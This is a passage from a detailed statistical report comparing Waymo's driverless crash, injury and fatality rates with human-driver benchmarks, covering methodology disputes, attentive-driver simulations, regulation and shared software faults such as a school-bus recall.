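| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
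| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes in which any airbag opened | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 64 | 203 | 68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes with a nonfatal injury | 14 | 74 | 81% |
| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 9 | 75 | 88% |
| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 2 | 25 | 92% |

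The three studies are less independent than they look, because all of them use Waymo's mileage and the first two also use its crash reports. Company crash reports can be unreliable. For example, NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise after Cruise failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. The claims study is a useful check because the other party files the claim, although Waymo employees helped write the study.

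The claims study also helps account for robotaxis being newer than many human-driven cars. When Swiss Re compared Waymo only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86 percent for property damage claims and 90 percent for injury claims. Better brakes and newer safety features therefore explain little of the difference, unless people who buy new cars are worse drivers.

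The results have also been stable as the service spread to new cities and the software changed many times. Waymo's researchers found 80 percent fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, close to the 82 percent after 271.3 million.

### How much depends on the researchers' judgment

The IIHS result depends on which crashes three researchers judged police-reportable. They applied the reasonable-person test, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they did not.

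Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents on public roads in the final sample. The researchers judged 25 of them reportable, 39 possibly reportable and 308 not reportable. They counted the 39 possible cases as reportable, which raised Waymo's rate. The next table compares the result under other choices with the human rate of 4.06 per million miles.

| Incidents counted | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with humans |
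|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clear cases | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clear and doubtful cases, as published | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those plus 16% of the rejected cases | 113 | 2.26 | 44% lower |
| Every incident | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The third row allows for a likely kind of mistake, which is that the researchers wrongly rejected some incidents. Across all companies, the federal data mentioned police involvement in 16 percent of the incidents they rejected. If all of those rejections were wrong, and Waymo's share was typical, its cars would still have crashed much less than people. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308 incidents, or 45 percent.

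The last row is the raw comparison, which counts Waymo's trivial contacts but not people's. People fail to report more than half of their crashes. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent of the collisions Waymo has reported so far were so slight that neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

Doyeon Jang tested the IIHS judgments another way for *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, by giving a language model a written version of the reasonable-person test. On a sample chosen to match the IIHS one, the model marked 26.8 percent of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6 percent for the researchers. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 61 percent instead of 68. The exact size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, but there would still be a reduction even with a good deal of error in the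 judgments.

### Crashes that a driver causes alone

If automated cars eliminate poor driving, the largest reductions should come in crashes that one driver can cause alone. These include crashes in which a car hits a tree, where usually no other driver is at fault, and rear-end crashes, where the driver behind was usually too close, too fast or not looking.

Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle crashes that injured someone, where human drivers would have had 72. They had none in which an airbag opened, compared with 54 expected for human drivers.

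Teoh and colleagues found 4 one-vehicle crashes, compared with 27 expected at the human rate, an 85 percent reduction. They classified crashes by the number of vehicles involved, so this category may include some collisions with pedestrians. Counting only crashes into fixed objects, they found 1, compared with an expected 6 or 7.

Waymo's cars also rarely ran into the car ahead. Over 50 million miles, they did so in two two-car crashes, while human drivers would have done so in about 22. This is the 91 percent reduction in the IIHS study. The estimate is rough because it is based on only two Waymo crashes, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 63 to 98 percent.

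Jang compared the share of crashes that belong to each type among automated cars with the share among human drivers. This method doesn't require mileage, so it can include companies that keep theirs secret. Of the 2,450 incidents reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2026, Jang compared the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for people, depending on which incidents counted as serious enough.

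Jang analyzed rear-end crashes with a method called quasi-induced exposure, which here compares how often a group of vehicles strikes others with how often it is struck. When two human drivers are in a rear-end crash, one strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio for human drivers as a group is 1. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.12 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one strike for every eight times they were struck. In the IIHS counts, Waymo vehicles struck others 2 times and were struck 13 times, a similar ratio of 0.15.

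A low ratio could mean that automated cars rear-end others less often or that others rear-end them more often, perhaps because the automated cars brake abruptly. Jang's data are not enough to fully separate these explanations, but the IIHS rates are enough for Waymo. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles far less often per mile than human drivers did, and were not rear-ended more often, so its low ratio comes from following other vehicles carefully.

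Jang also found a reason to be wary of the companies' written accounts. The contact points recorded on the federal form showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. The language model, given only the companies' narratives, identified 7 of them, even though it was instructed to ignore fault and go by the point of contact. Jang therefore calculated the striking ratio from the recorded contact points. The IIHS researchers relied on the narratives to decide which vehicle had struck the other, so they may have missed some crashes in which a Waymo was the striking vehicle, though they read more carefully than a program that codes thousands of reports.

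The pattern across crash types is better evidence than any one number. Waymo's cars had 97 percent fewer single-vehicle injury crashes than the human benchmark, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which include those where another driver hits the Waymo from behind. The reduction was much larger for the crashes that depend most on the car's own driving. If the benchmark were simply too high, every type of crash would look rarer by roughly the same proportion.

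This still doesn't show that sobriety is the reason. A sober driver who glances at a phone can also hit the car ahead, and a driverless car with sensors facing in all directions may avoid crashes that even careful drivers have.

### Why the San Francisco benchmarks differ fivefold

The two main studies give very different crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. If Waymo's benchmark were five times too high, its 90 percent reduction in the city would be much smaller.

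Waymo's and IIHS's results differ partly because only Waymo adjusts for crashes that aren't reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | IIHS benchmark | Remaining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
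| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 1.0 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 | 1.6 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 | 3.6 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for nearly all of the difference. The close match may be partly luck, since the studies also use different boundaries and years. But it suggests that Waymo's method does not inflate human crash rates everywhere, and that the remaining gap has to do with San Francisco itself.

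The most likely explanation is geography. Teoh and colleagues used the Census Bureau's entire urbanized area, which includes Oakland and other places around the bay. During their study, Waymo's driverless cars stayed roughly within the dense city and county of San Francisco. Waymo uses the county and gives more weight to the parts where its cars drive most.

To illustrate this weighting, suppose people have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the outer districts, and drive the same number of miles in each. Their average is 5. If Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, its fair benchmark is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. Adding quiet suburbs to the area would lower the human average further without making downtown any safer.

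The choice of years matters less. The IIHS figures for San Francisco cover 2022 to 2024, and the human rate dropped from 1.39 to 1.09 per million miles in 2024. It fell because the official mileage estimate jumped from 8.2 billion to 10.5 billion, while the number of vehicles in injury crashes hardly changed, from 11,424 to 11,470. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage. Leaving out 2024 would raise their benchmark by about 9 percent, from 1.27 to 1.39.

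Multiplying the pieces together recovers the whole gap:

6.71 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 5.3 ≈ 1.47 (unreported crashes) × 1.09 (the 2024 mileage) × 3.3 (location and everything else)

The last factor is what remains after the other two, so it may reflect more than location. California's police records often lacked coordinates, so the IIHS researchers had to match crashes to the area by place name. Any crashes they missed would make their benchmark too low. Waymo publishes data on human crashes, human mileage and its own mileage for small cells of each city, so an outside researcher could work out how much the weighting contributes.

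Waymo's benchmark is the better one for judging its cars on the streets where they drive. The IIHS comparison is between robotaxis in a crowded city and people driving around the suburbs, which probably explains why Waymo's reduction in all police-reportable crashes was only 35 percent in San Francisco but 76 percent in Phoenix. But the state mileage figures used in Waymo's weighting are yearly averages, so they don't show how much people drive at night, when crash rates are higher. In the IIHS data, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. Either Waymo does more of its driving at night than people do, which would make its benchmark too low, or its cars do relatively worse in the dark.

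The IIHS filter also removes minor injuries from Waymo's crashes, which reduces the effect of the fivefold disagreement on the result. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's count and 0.31 by the IIHS count, so the reductions compared with human drivers are 90 and 76 percent, respectively.

Waymo's injury rate is lower than the human rate even in the comparison least favorable to Waymo. Waymo's own broad count gives a rate of 0.67, while the low IIHS benchmark for human drivers is 1.27, so Waymo's rate is 47 percent lower. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it includes injuries not reported to the police only on Waymo's side, and because it compares Waymo's driving on city streets with human driving across a whole region.

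Across all five cities, removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 82 percent to about 74 percent. The figures for serious-injury crashes and airbag deployments never included that correction.

### Empty cars

About half of the crashed Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty, and Jang found that 52 percent of the driverless cars in the federal crash reports were empty too. Some of the reduction in injuries might therefore come from empty seats rather than good driving.

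Jang estimated how much empty cars affect the comparison of crash severity, using crashes that involved an injury, a tow or a deployed airbag. At least one person was hurt in 66 percent of the human crashes but only 28 percent of the driverless ones, a gap of about 38 percentage points. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44 percent, which narrows the gap to 22 points. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash hurt someone. The adjustment is imperfect because cars carrying passengers may take different routes at different hours from cars on their way to a depot.

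A similar adjustment can be made to the IIHS crash rates. Of the 33 occupied Waymos, 15 were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 6 of the 31 empty ones. If the empty cars had carried passengers and had injuries at the same rate as the occupied cars, those 6 would have been about 14. Waymo's total would rise from 21 to 29, and its reduction compared with people would shrink from 75 to 66 percent. (Both figures are lower than the 81 percent in the study because they count crashes of unknown severity as injuries on both sides.)

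Crashes that opened an airbag fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes, and those that opened an airbag in the Waymo itself fell by 95 percent. Waymo says that its airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty seats can't explain these declines.

### Small samples in Austin and among cyclists

Austin was the only city in the IIHS study where Waymo did not do better than people, but Waymo had only two police-reportable crashes there in 555,000 miles. That is 3.60 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.48 for human drivers. One crash fewer would have put Waymo's rate 48 percent below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55 percent above. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

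Waymo has now driven 21.1 million driverless miles in Austin, almost 40 times as many as the earlier figures covered. Waymo reports that its cars there have had 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports no serious-injury crashes, compared with an expected three or four for human drivers. The newer figures use a different definition of a crash, but they give little reason to think that Austin is an exception.

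Teoh and colleagues counted 3 Waymo crashes that involved a cyclist, when the human rate would predict between 2 and 3. That is 19 percent more, but the difference could easily be chance. In Waymo's larger dataset, its cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, 86 percent fewer than the 65 expected, and 7 with pedestrians, 93 percent fewer than the 93 expected.

Crash results for a single city are generally less reliable than the total for all cities. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities to calculate how much weight an insurer should give each city's own crash record. A weight of 1 means relying only on that record, and 0 means relying only on the average across cities. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so an insurer setting a price for one city should rely mostly on the average.

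### Slow streets and freeways

None of these comparisons includes freeway driving. The IIHS study left freeways out because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them before 2025, and Waymo still leaves them out of its own comparisons because it has driven too few freeway miles to compare. Excluding freeways for both human drivers and driverless cars keeps the comparison fair, but it omits 22 percent of human drivers' crash involvements in the IIHS data.

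Even away from freeways, Waymo's cars appear to drive on slower roads than people do. Nearly half of their police-reportable crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. None happened where the limit was above 45 mph, compared with 20 percent of the human crashes. The speed limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human crashes, so the true difference may be somewhat smaller.

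This could bias the results in either direction. Slow city streets tend to have more crashes per mile because they have more junctions, parked cars and pedestrians, but crashes at low speed do less damage. The difference could therefore make Waymo look worse in a count of all crashes and better in a count of serious ones. Weighting by location should remove part of the bias from Waymo's own figures, but the weights apply to whole areas, and a single area can contain both a quiet side street and a fast main road.

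Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, Waymo leaves that crash out. The same rule applies to human drivers in police records, but the comparison would still miss some harm if robotaxis cause such crashes more often than people do.

### Tesla, Zoox and other fleets

These studies provide crash rates only for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars, 41 of them driverless, and 10 involving Zoox cars. Without mileage, these counts don't show how safe either fleet was.

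The researchers judged 35 percent of Cruise's incidents reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. Cruise may have had worse crashes or fewer trivial ones. In driverless operation, they thought Cruise's car was or may have been the main contributor in 9 of its 41 reportable crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

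Leaving out Waymo raises Jang's ratio only from 0.12 to 0.14, so other companies' driverless cars also seem to rear-end others much less often than others rear-end them. However, the confidence interval without Waymo runs from 0 to 0.45, and most of the remaining cars probably belonged to Cruise, which no longer operates. The result suggests that driverless cars generally follow other vehicles carefully, but a fleet could do that and still crash often in other ways.

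Tesla's robotaxis in Austin may have crashed more often than people did in 2025, according to one report, whereas Waymo's record suggests that its cars crash less often than people do. Jang's federal data include any robotaxi company that files reports in the United States, but the paper gives no separate results for Tesla or Zoox. Chinese fleets operating in China do not file these reports, so the American studies don't measure their safety.

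### What the data can say about deaths

Deaths are the main reason to worry about poor drivers, but they are the hardest outcome to measure. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be expected to be involved in 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million driverless miles in the study. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

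Over 271.3 million miles, the human rate predicts 6 involvements:

4,895 ÷ 221,992 million × 271.3 million ≈ 6.0

Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious-injury crashes, and its figures imply 3 in total. So at most 3 of its crashes were fatal, not counting any for which it was still waiting for a police report. Because the number of fatal crashes among the 3 is unknown, the table gives, for each possible number, the chance that a fleet with the human rate would do at least that well by luck.

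| Fatal crashes, if 6 were expected | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 or fewer | 2% |
| 2 or fewer | 6% |
| 3 or fewer | 15% |

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have 6 fatal crashes. By the usual 5 percent standard, none or one would be convincing evidence of a lower death rate, but two or three would not. This comparison favors Waymo, because the human rate includes faster roads than its cars mostly use, and fatal crashes are more likely at high speed. If the expected number on Waymo's streets were 3, even having no fatal crashes would be only borderline evidence.

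Waymo says it has not driven enough to test deaths separately. A calculation of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real difference, supports this. To show a reduction over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's fleet would have to record no more than one fatal crash. If its true rate of fatal crashes were half the human rate, the chance of that would be only about one in five. If its true rate were 80 percent below the human rate, the chance would be about two in three.

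The fall in serious injuries, from an expected 58 crashes to three, is too large to be due to luck. It makes a fall in deaths likely, because crashes that seriously injure people have much in common with crashes that kill them. But a fleet could in principle prevent many serious injuries and still have a few unusually deadly faults, so researchers need to count deaths too.

If Waymo's cars had half as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers, Waymo would need roughly 900 million driverless miles to have about a four in five chance of detecting the difference. At its recent pace of 16 million miles a month, it would reach that total around the end of 2029, or sooner if its fleet grows.

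## Whether they match a sober and attentive driver

Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average human driver, but so does a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues used a human benchmark that includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, partly because an overall average is quick to calculate. A stricter benchmark matters to careful drivers thinking of switching to robotaxis, and to governments deciding how well automated cars must drive.

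### Taking poor driving out of the average

To calculate a crash rate for sober drivers, researchers have to remove drunk drivers' crashes and also their miles. If drunk drivers have a share *c* of the crashes and drive a share *m* of the miles, the rate for everyone else is

average rate × (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

Suppose that drunk drivers account for 25 percent of a city's fatal crash involvements and 2 percent of its miles. Excluding them would lower an average rate of 2.2 fatal involvements per 100 million miles to about 1.7 (2.2 × 0.75 ÷ 0.98).

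Nobody records how many miles people drive drunk, but the share is surely small, so a rough guess is enough here. Distraction is a bigger problem because people drive distracted much of the time. The table shows how the benchmark changes under different assumptions about mileage.

| Driving removed | Share of crashes | Share of all driving | Change in benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk | 25% | 1% | −24% |
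| Drunk | 25% | 4% | −22% |
| Distracted | 68% | 40% | −47% |
| Distracted | 68% | 52% | −34% |
| Distracted | 68% | 60% | −21% |

The fourth row uses figures measured from the recorded driving that Goodall analyzed, and the other rows are hypothetical. Misjudging the amount of distracted driving by about ten percentage points could make an attentive driver look much better or worse.

Waymo says it does not publish a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because the mileage data is missing. People drift in and out of that condition, and nobody knows how many miles they drive while in it. Waymo says that even impaired drivers' mileage is difficult to estimate for a particular city.

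Goodall's estimate that a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver would crash a third less often than average is therefore useful but uncertain. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues raise another doubt in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, citing research in which drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to do something else distracting. This is a good reason not to expect a phone ban to produce ideal drivers, but it matters less for a benchmark, which only has to describe good driving.

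People can also drive better than the sober, attentive standard. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) describes the study that Goodall used, in which drivers with a child in the back seat crashed half as often as alert, attentive and sober drivers. Parents may take fewer risks with a child in the car, or they may make more of their trips in daylight on familiar roads.

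The next table applies Goodall's ratios to the IIHS benchmark of 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles and compares the results with Waymo's rate of 1.28.

| Human driver | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious | 2.71 | 53% lower |
| With a child in the back seat | 1.35 | 5% lower |

By this rough measure, Waymo's cars crash about half as often as a good driver and about as often as a parent with a child in the car. The ratios come from a study that counted even low-speed bumps, and the calculation assumes they also hold for crashes serious enough to report to the police. They probably don't hold for fatal crashes, where alcohol plays a much larger part and a sober driver should therefore beat the average by more.

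### How Waymo models an attentive driver

Waymo avoids the mileage problem by simulating an attentive driver in particular emergencies. The model, NIEON, estimates when a driver would notice the danger, how long they would take to respond, and how hard they would brake or swerve.

The model starts with what a driver expects. Someone following a car on an open freeway expects it to keep going, so its brake lights come as a surprise, but they wouldn't if there were a red light ahead. The ramp-up time runs from the first surprising sign of danger until the danger is clear. In a rear-end conflict, the danger counts as clear once the car ahead is growing in the driver's view by about 3 degrees per second.

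For rear-end conflicts, Waymo's researchers arrived at this formula, in seconds:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The driver responds in 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once, and in about 1.6 seconds if it takes two seconds to become clear. These times include moving a foot to the brake. An older approach used a fixed 1.25 seconds for responding to brake lights, which is too slow for a sudden emergency and too fast for a gradual one.

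The formula is based on only 36 crashes and near-crashes from the SHRP 2 study, after the researchers removed drivers who had looked away or were drowsy. Ramp-up time explains about 30 percent of the variation in how quickly the remaining drivers responded, so real attentive drivers differ a lot from one another. Waymo has fitted similar formulas to other data for other kinds of conflict. In each case, the model driver always responds in the predicted time.

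Once it responds, the model driver reaches full braking in a little over a quarter of a second. It then slows at 8.3 meters per second squared, about 85 percent of the acceleration of gravity. At 40 mph, it would stop about 108 feet after the first sign of a sudden danger, or about 163 feet if the danger took two seconds to become clear. It can also swerve while braking. The researchers based the strength of these maneuvers on what people did in real crashes and near-crashes, and ruled out swerves that would leave the road or hit something beside it.

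Waymo's software drives the simulated car until an emergency begins, and then the model driver takes over at the speed and position the software chose. The test therefore compares only their reactions to emergencies. It can't show whether Waymo's software is better than a sober person at avoiding emergencies.

### Replaying fatal crashes

In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues ran Waymo's software in simulations of real crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where the company runs a taxi service. Chandler had 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017. The researchers obtained records for 92, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 without knowing that the client was Waymo or what the work was for.

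The researchers then dropped crashes that Waymo's minivan could not have been in, such as those on roads with limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes, in which the software could take the place of 91 drivers. Some of these drivers had started the conflict by doing something unexpected, such as running a red light, and the others had to respond.

In their later study, Scanlon and colleagues added the NIEON model to the cases that had become emergencies.

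| Role of the simulated Waymo | Cases | Avoided by Waymo | Avoided by NIEON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced the driver who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | Not tested |
| Responded, with no emergency action needed | 20 | 20 | Not tested |
| Responded, with emergency action needed | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Hit from behind | 3 | 0 | Not tested |

In the 16 emergencies, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent compared with the original crashes, and the model driver reduced it by 84 percent. Both avoided all seven emergencies that involved a pedestrian, a cyclist or a head-on conflict. In all six of the model driver's crashes, another vehicle turned left across its path. In three of them, it had not begun to brake or swerve before impact. Waymo's software did better mainly because it responded earlier.

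A difference of two crashes is weak evidence. The more convincing result is that Waymo's software had a lower injury risk in all six cases where the model driver crashed. If the two were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 64, though the six cases were too alike to really count as separate tests.

The simulations suggest that careful driving matters more than fast reactions. Waymo's software avoided a crash in 72 of the 91 cases (79 percent) without any emergency maneuver. In 36 cases, the software was responding to someone else and could have avoided a crash. Its caution prevented 20 of those crashes. In the other 16, the model driver's reactions would have prevented 10 crashes, while Waymo's own reactions prevented 12. A sober human who drove as cautiously as Waymo's software would therefore get most of the same benefit.

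Waymo avoided the crash in all 52 simulated cases where it replaced the driver who started the conflict. This result is harder to interpret because police had reported that many of the drivers in these crashes were impaired. A sober driver would probably have avoided starting many of the conflicts too, but nobody has simulated how many.

The model driver's injury risk depends on the speed at which it takes over from Waymo. In one left-turn case, its risk was slightly higher than that of the person in the real crash. The real driver had been traveling just below the speed limit, while the model driver started at Waymo's speed, exactly the limit.

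### What a company can show by testing itself

Waymo built the model driver, the simulator and the software under test, and it employed all four researchers who ran the comparison. They took two precautions: they started from every fatal crash in the city, so they could not pick only easy ones, and they assumed unusually long computing delays for Waymo's software. But they did not test equipment failures, and the reconstructions mostly left out other traffic, which might have blocked a swerve.

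Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark for new software. It can make the test harder or easier by changing the model's settings (*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, 2022). For example, changing the 0.63 in the response formula makes the model respond like a faster or slower group of people. Waymo (2022) reported that its software consistently showed "comparable or better performance than NIEON", which is impressive only if the model fairly represents a good driver.

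Outsiders have not supplied a fully independent alternative. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents a newer model of how people avoid collisions. Its team included four Waymo employees, and Waymo paid for part of the work at Delft University of Technology. These ties don't make the model wrong, but an independent laboratory could provide stronger evidence by choosing its own crashes and setting its own standard for the human driver.

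The Chandler results are also old. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) published the comparison as an SAE paper, but with the same 16 emergencies and the same scores as in 2022. The scores are therefore for software that Waymo has since replaced many times, presumably with better versions.

### A forecast from 2020

IIHS estimated in 2020 that automated cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if they took the same risks as people, a figure the industry disputed. IIHS's *Status Report* (2020) attributed 61 percent of crashes to poor decisions, such as speeding or misjudging what another driver was about to do, which better sensors alone would not fix.

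Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group of self-driving companies and researchers, objected that automated cars would obey the law. It said that 72 percent of the crashes were avoidable, counting those caused by speeding and traffic violations, according to Fudzilla's *Self driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes*. The figure seems to be the sum of three numbers from the IIHS study. WRAL TechWire reported that 34 percent of crashes came from perception errors alone or incapacitation, 23 percent involved speeding, and 15 percent involved illegal maneuvers. Adding these counts a crash twice if the driver was both speeding and making an illegal maneuver, and it assumes that a driver who had obeyed the law would not have crashed.

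Waymo's 68 percent reduction in police-reportable crashes is much closer to the industry group's figure. Waymo's largest reductions were in single-vehicle crashes and crashes into the car ahead, which depend heavily on a driver's choice of speed and following distance.

The comparison is loose. Waymo's cars share the road with human drivers who still hit them, which makes a large reduction in crashes harder than in the fully automated country that IIHS imagined. On the other hand, the crashes in the forecast were serious enough to need a tow truck and an ambulance, while Waymo's record comes mostly from slow streets. Still, IIHS was right that design choices would decide the outcome.

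### What the law asks of an automated driver

British law comes closest to requiring that automated cars match a good human driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: that automated vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that their use make roads in Great Britain safer overall. A car slightly safer than the average driver could meet the second aim but not the first.

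The phrase is familiar from British criminal law, which defines dangerous driving as driving far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that test to one person's behavior on one occasion. It is harder to apply to a fleet, because the Act doesn't specify a crash rate, and a fleet may drive better than a careful person in most situations and worse in a few.

A 2021 United Nations regulation is more specific but much narrower, covering automated lane keeping on highways. According to Scanlon and colleagues, it sets the required performance using a model driver with a fixed response time. They object that people respond faster when a danger develops faster. If they are right, the standard is too lenient in the most sudden emergencies, when a quick response matters most.

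The United States has no equivalent benchmark. Federal law requires NHTSA to order a remedy for any defect that poses an "unreasonable risk", even if the vehicle meets every federal standard. When Goodall reviewed the rules in 2021, no state or federal regulation barred automated vehicles that exceeded a set rate of crashes, injuries or deaths. He suggested that a known benchmark could help define which risks are unreasonable.

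American regulators have no rule that an automated fleet must drive as well as a sober person, so companies mostly decide for themselves whether their cars are safe enough. Waymo says that its published crash statistics are not meant to show this. It makes that decision before releasing new software, using its own safety case and approval guidelines. Regulators can still act against a particular dangerous fault, even if the fleet's average safety record is excellent.

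### Whether to wait for something better

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND argued that governments should not wait for excellent automated cars. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They found that allowing them early would generally save more lives, because people would keep dying in ordinary crashes during the wait.

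Suppose a region has 1,000 road deaths a year, and automated cars could do a fifth of its driving. Cars that are 10 percent safer would save 20 lives a year, and cars that are 75 percent safer would save 150. If the cars stay 10 percent safer for ten years and then become 75 percent safer, starting now would save 200 more lives than waiting for the better cars.

But if the early cars never improved, the region that waited would catch up within two years of starting. The case for starting early therefore depends on the cars continuing to improve. Waymo's cars have improved, but a company that ran out of money or stopped updating its cars could leave a mediocre system on the road for years.

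Early crashes could also provoke a public backlash that delays the better cars. In the example, a 16-month delay would cancel out all 200 lives saved. Uber and Cruise each ended their robotaxi programs after one notorious crash. The surveys that Goodall reviewed also suggest that people want far more than a 10 percent improvement. In one, researchers concluded from the answers of 499 residents of Tianjin, China, that the risk would be tolerable only if automated cars were 75 to 80 percent safer than human drivers. The researchers gave respondents a human death rate that was about a quarter of the actual American rate, which may have affected their answers.

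In another survey, 81 percent of 504 people rated themselves safer than the median driver, and most wanted an automated car to be safer than they thought they were. These are stated preferences, which may change once people's neighbors are riding in robotaxis without trouble.

By Goodall's estimate, a sober, attentive driver who switched to an automated car that crashes 10 percent less often than the average driver would crash about 35 percent more often than before (0.90 ÷ 0.67). A drunk driver who switched would be much safer, and so would everyone nearby. A robotaxi that is barely better than average might therefore make sense as a ride home from a bar but be a poor replacement for a careful commuter's own driving.

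A regulator also could not easily confirm that such a car was saving lives. A fleet would need to drive about 27 billion miles, roughly a hundred times Waymo's driverless total, to give the regulator an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent reduction in fatal crashes. The regulator could detect a 10 percent reduction in police-reportable crashes after about 150 million miles, but a car could have fewer of those crashes and still cause more deaths.

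Waymo is well past the safety threshold that Kalra and Groves proposed, so their argument now matters most for its competitors. The argument is also weaker than it was when every automated car was unproven. Waymo's cars crash far less than people do, so a city that turns away a new company whose cars are barely safer than the average driver may lose little, provided Waymo operates there and can carry as many people.

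## How automated cars drive badly in ways of their own

Waymo's low crash rate already reflects its software's mistakes, but it leaves out dangerous driving that happened to hurt nobody. It can also hide the chance that many cars will fail on the same day. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* that automation moves some risk into new kinds of failure. The best-documented examples come from Waymo, which must explain each software recall in a public filing.

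### Faults that every car shares

A drunk driver makes mistakes in only one car, but a software error can be a shared fault, which recurs in any car in the fleet that encounters the conditions that trigger it.

Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 cars, and every car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day.

| | Separate faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| How failures happen | Each car fails independently | Every car fails on one day in 1,000 |
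| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Expected failures in ten years | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Chance of ten or more failures on a given day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of no failures in 100 days | Practically zero | 90% |

A city could cope with one failure a day, but a thousand at once would overwhelm its ambulances. The fleet with the shared fault is also harder to judge in advance, because a regulator who watched it for 100 days would probably see no failures.

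Real fleets fall between these extremes, because a fault affects only the cars that encounter the conditions that trigger it. Human drivers aren't fully independent either, since an ice storm or New Year's Eve makes many of them dangerous at once.

Someone could also deliberately trigger a shared fault. Chen and colleagues describe research in which a small addition to a stop sign made a vision system classify it as a speed limit sign. A robotaxi with lidar and a detailed map might not make the same mistake, but a trick that worked on one car would probably work on the rest of its fleet.

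### Stopped school buses

Drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too early.

The cause was a feature meant to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, explains that the feature caused no such problem until a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus, and moved the car to clear the way.

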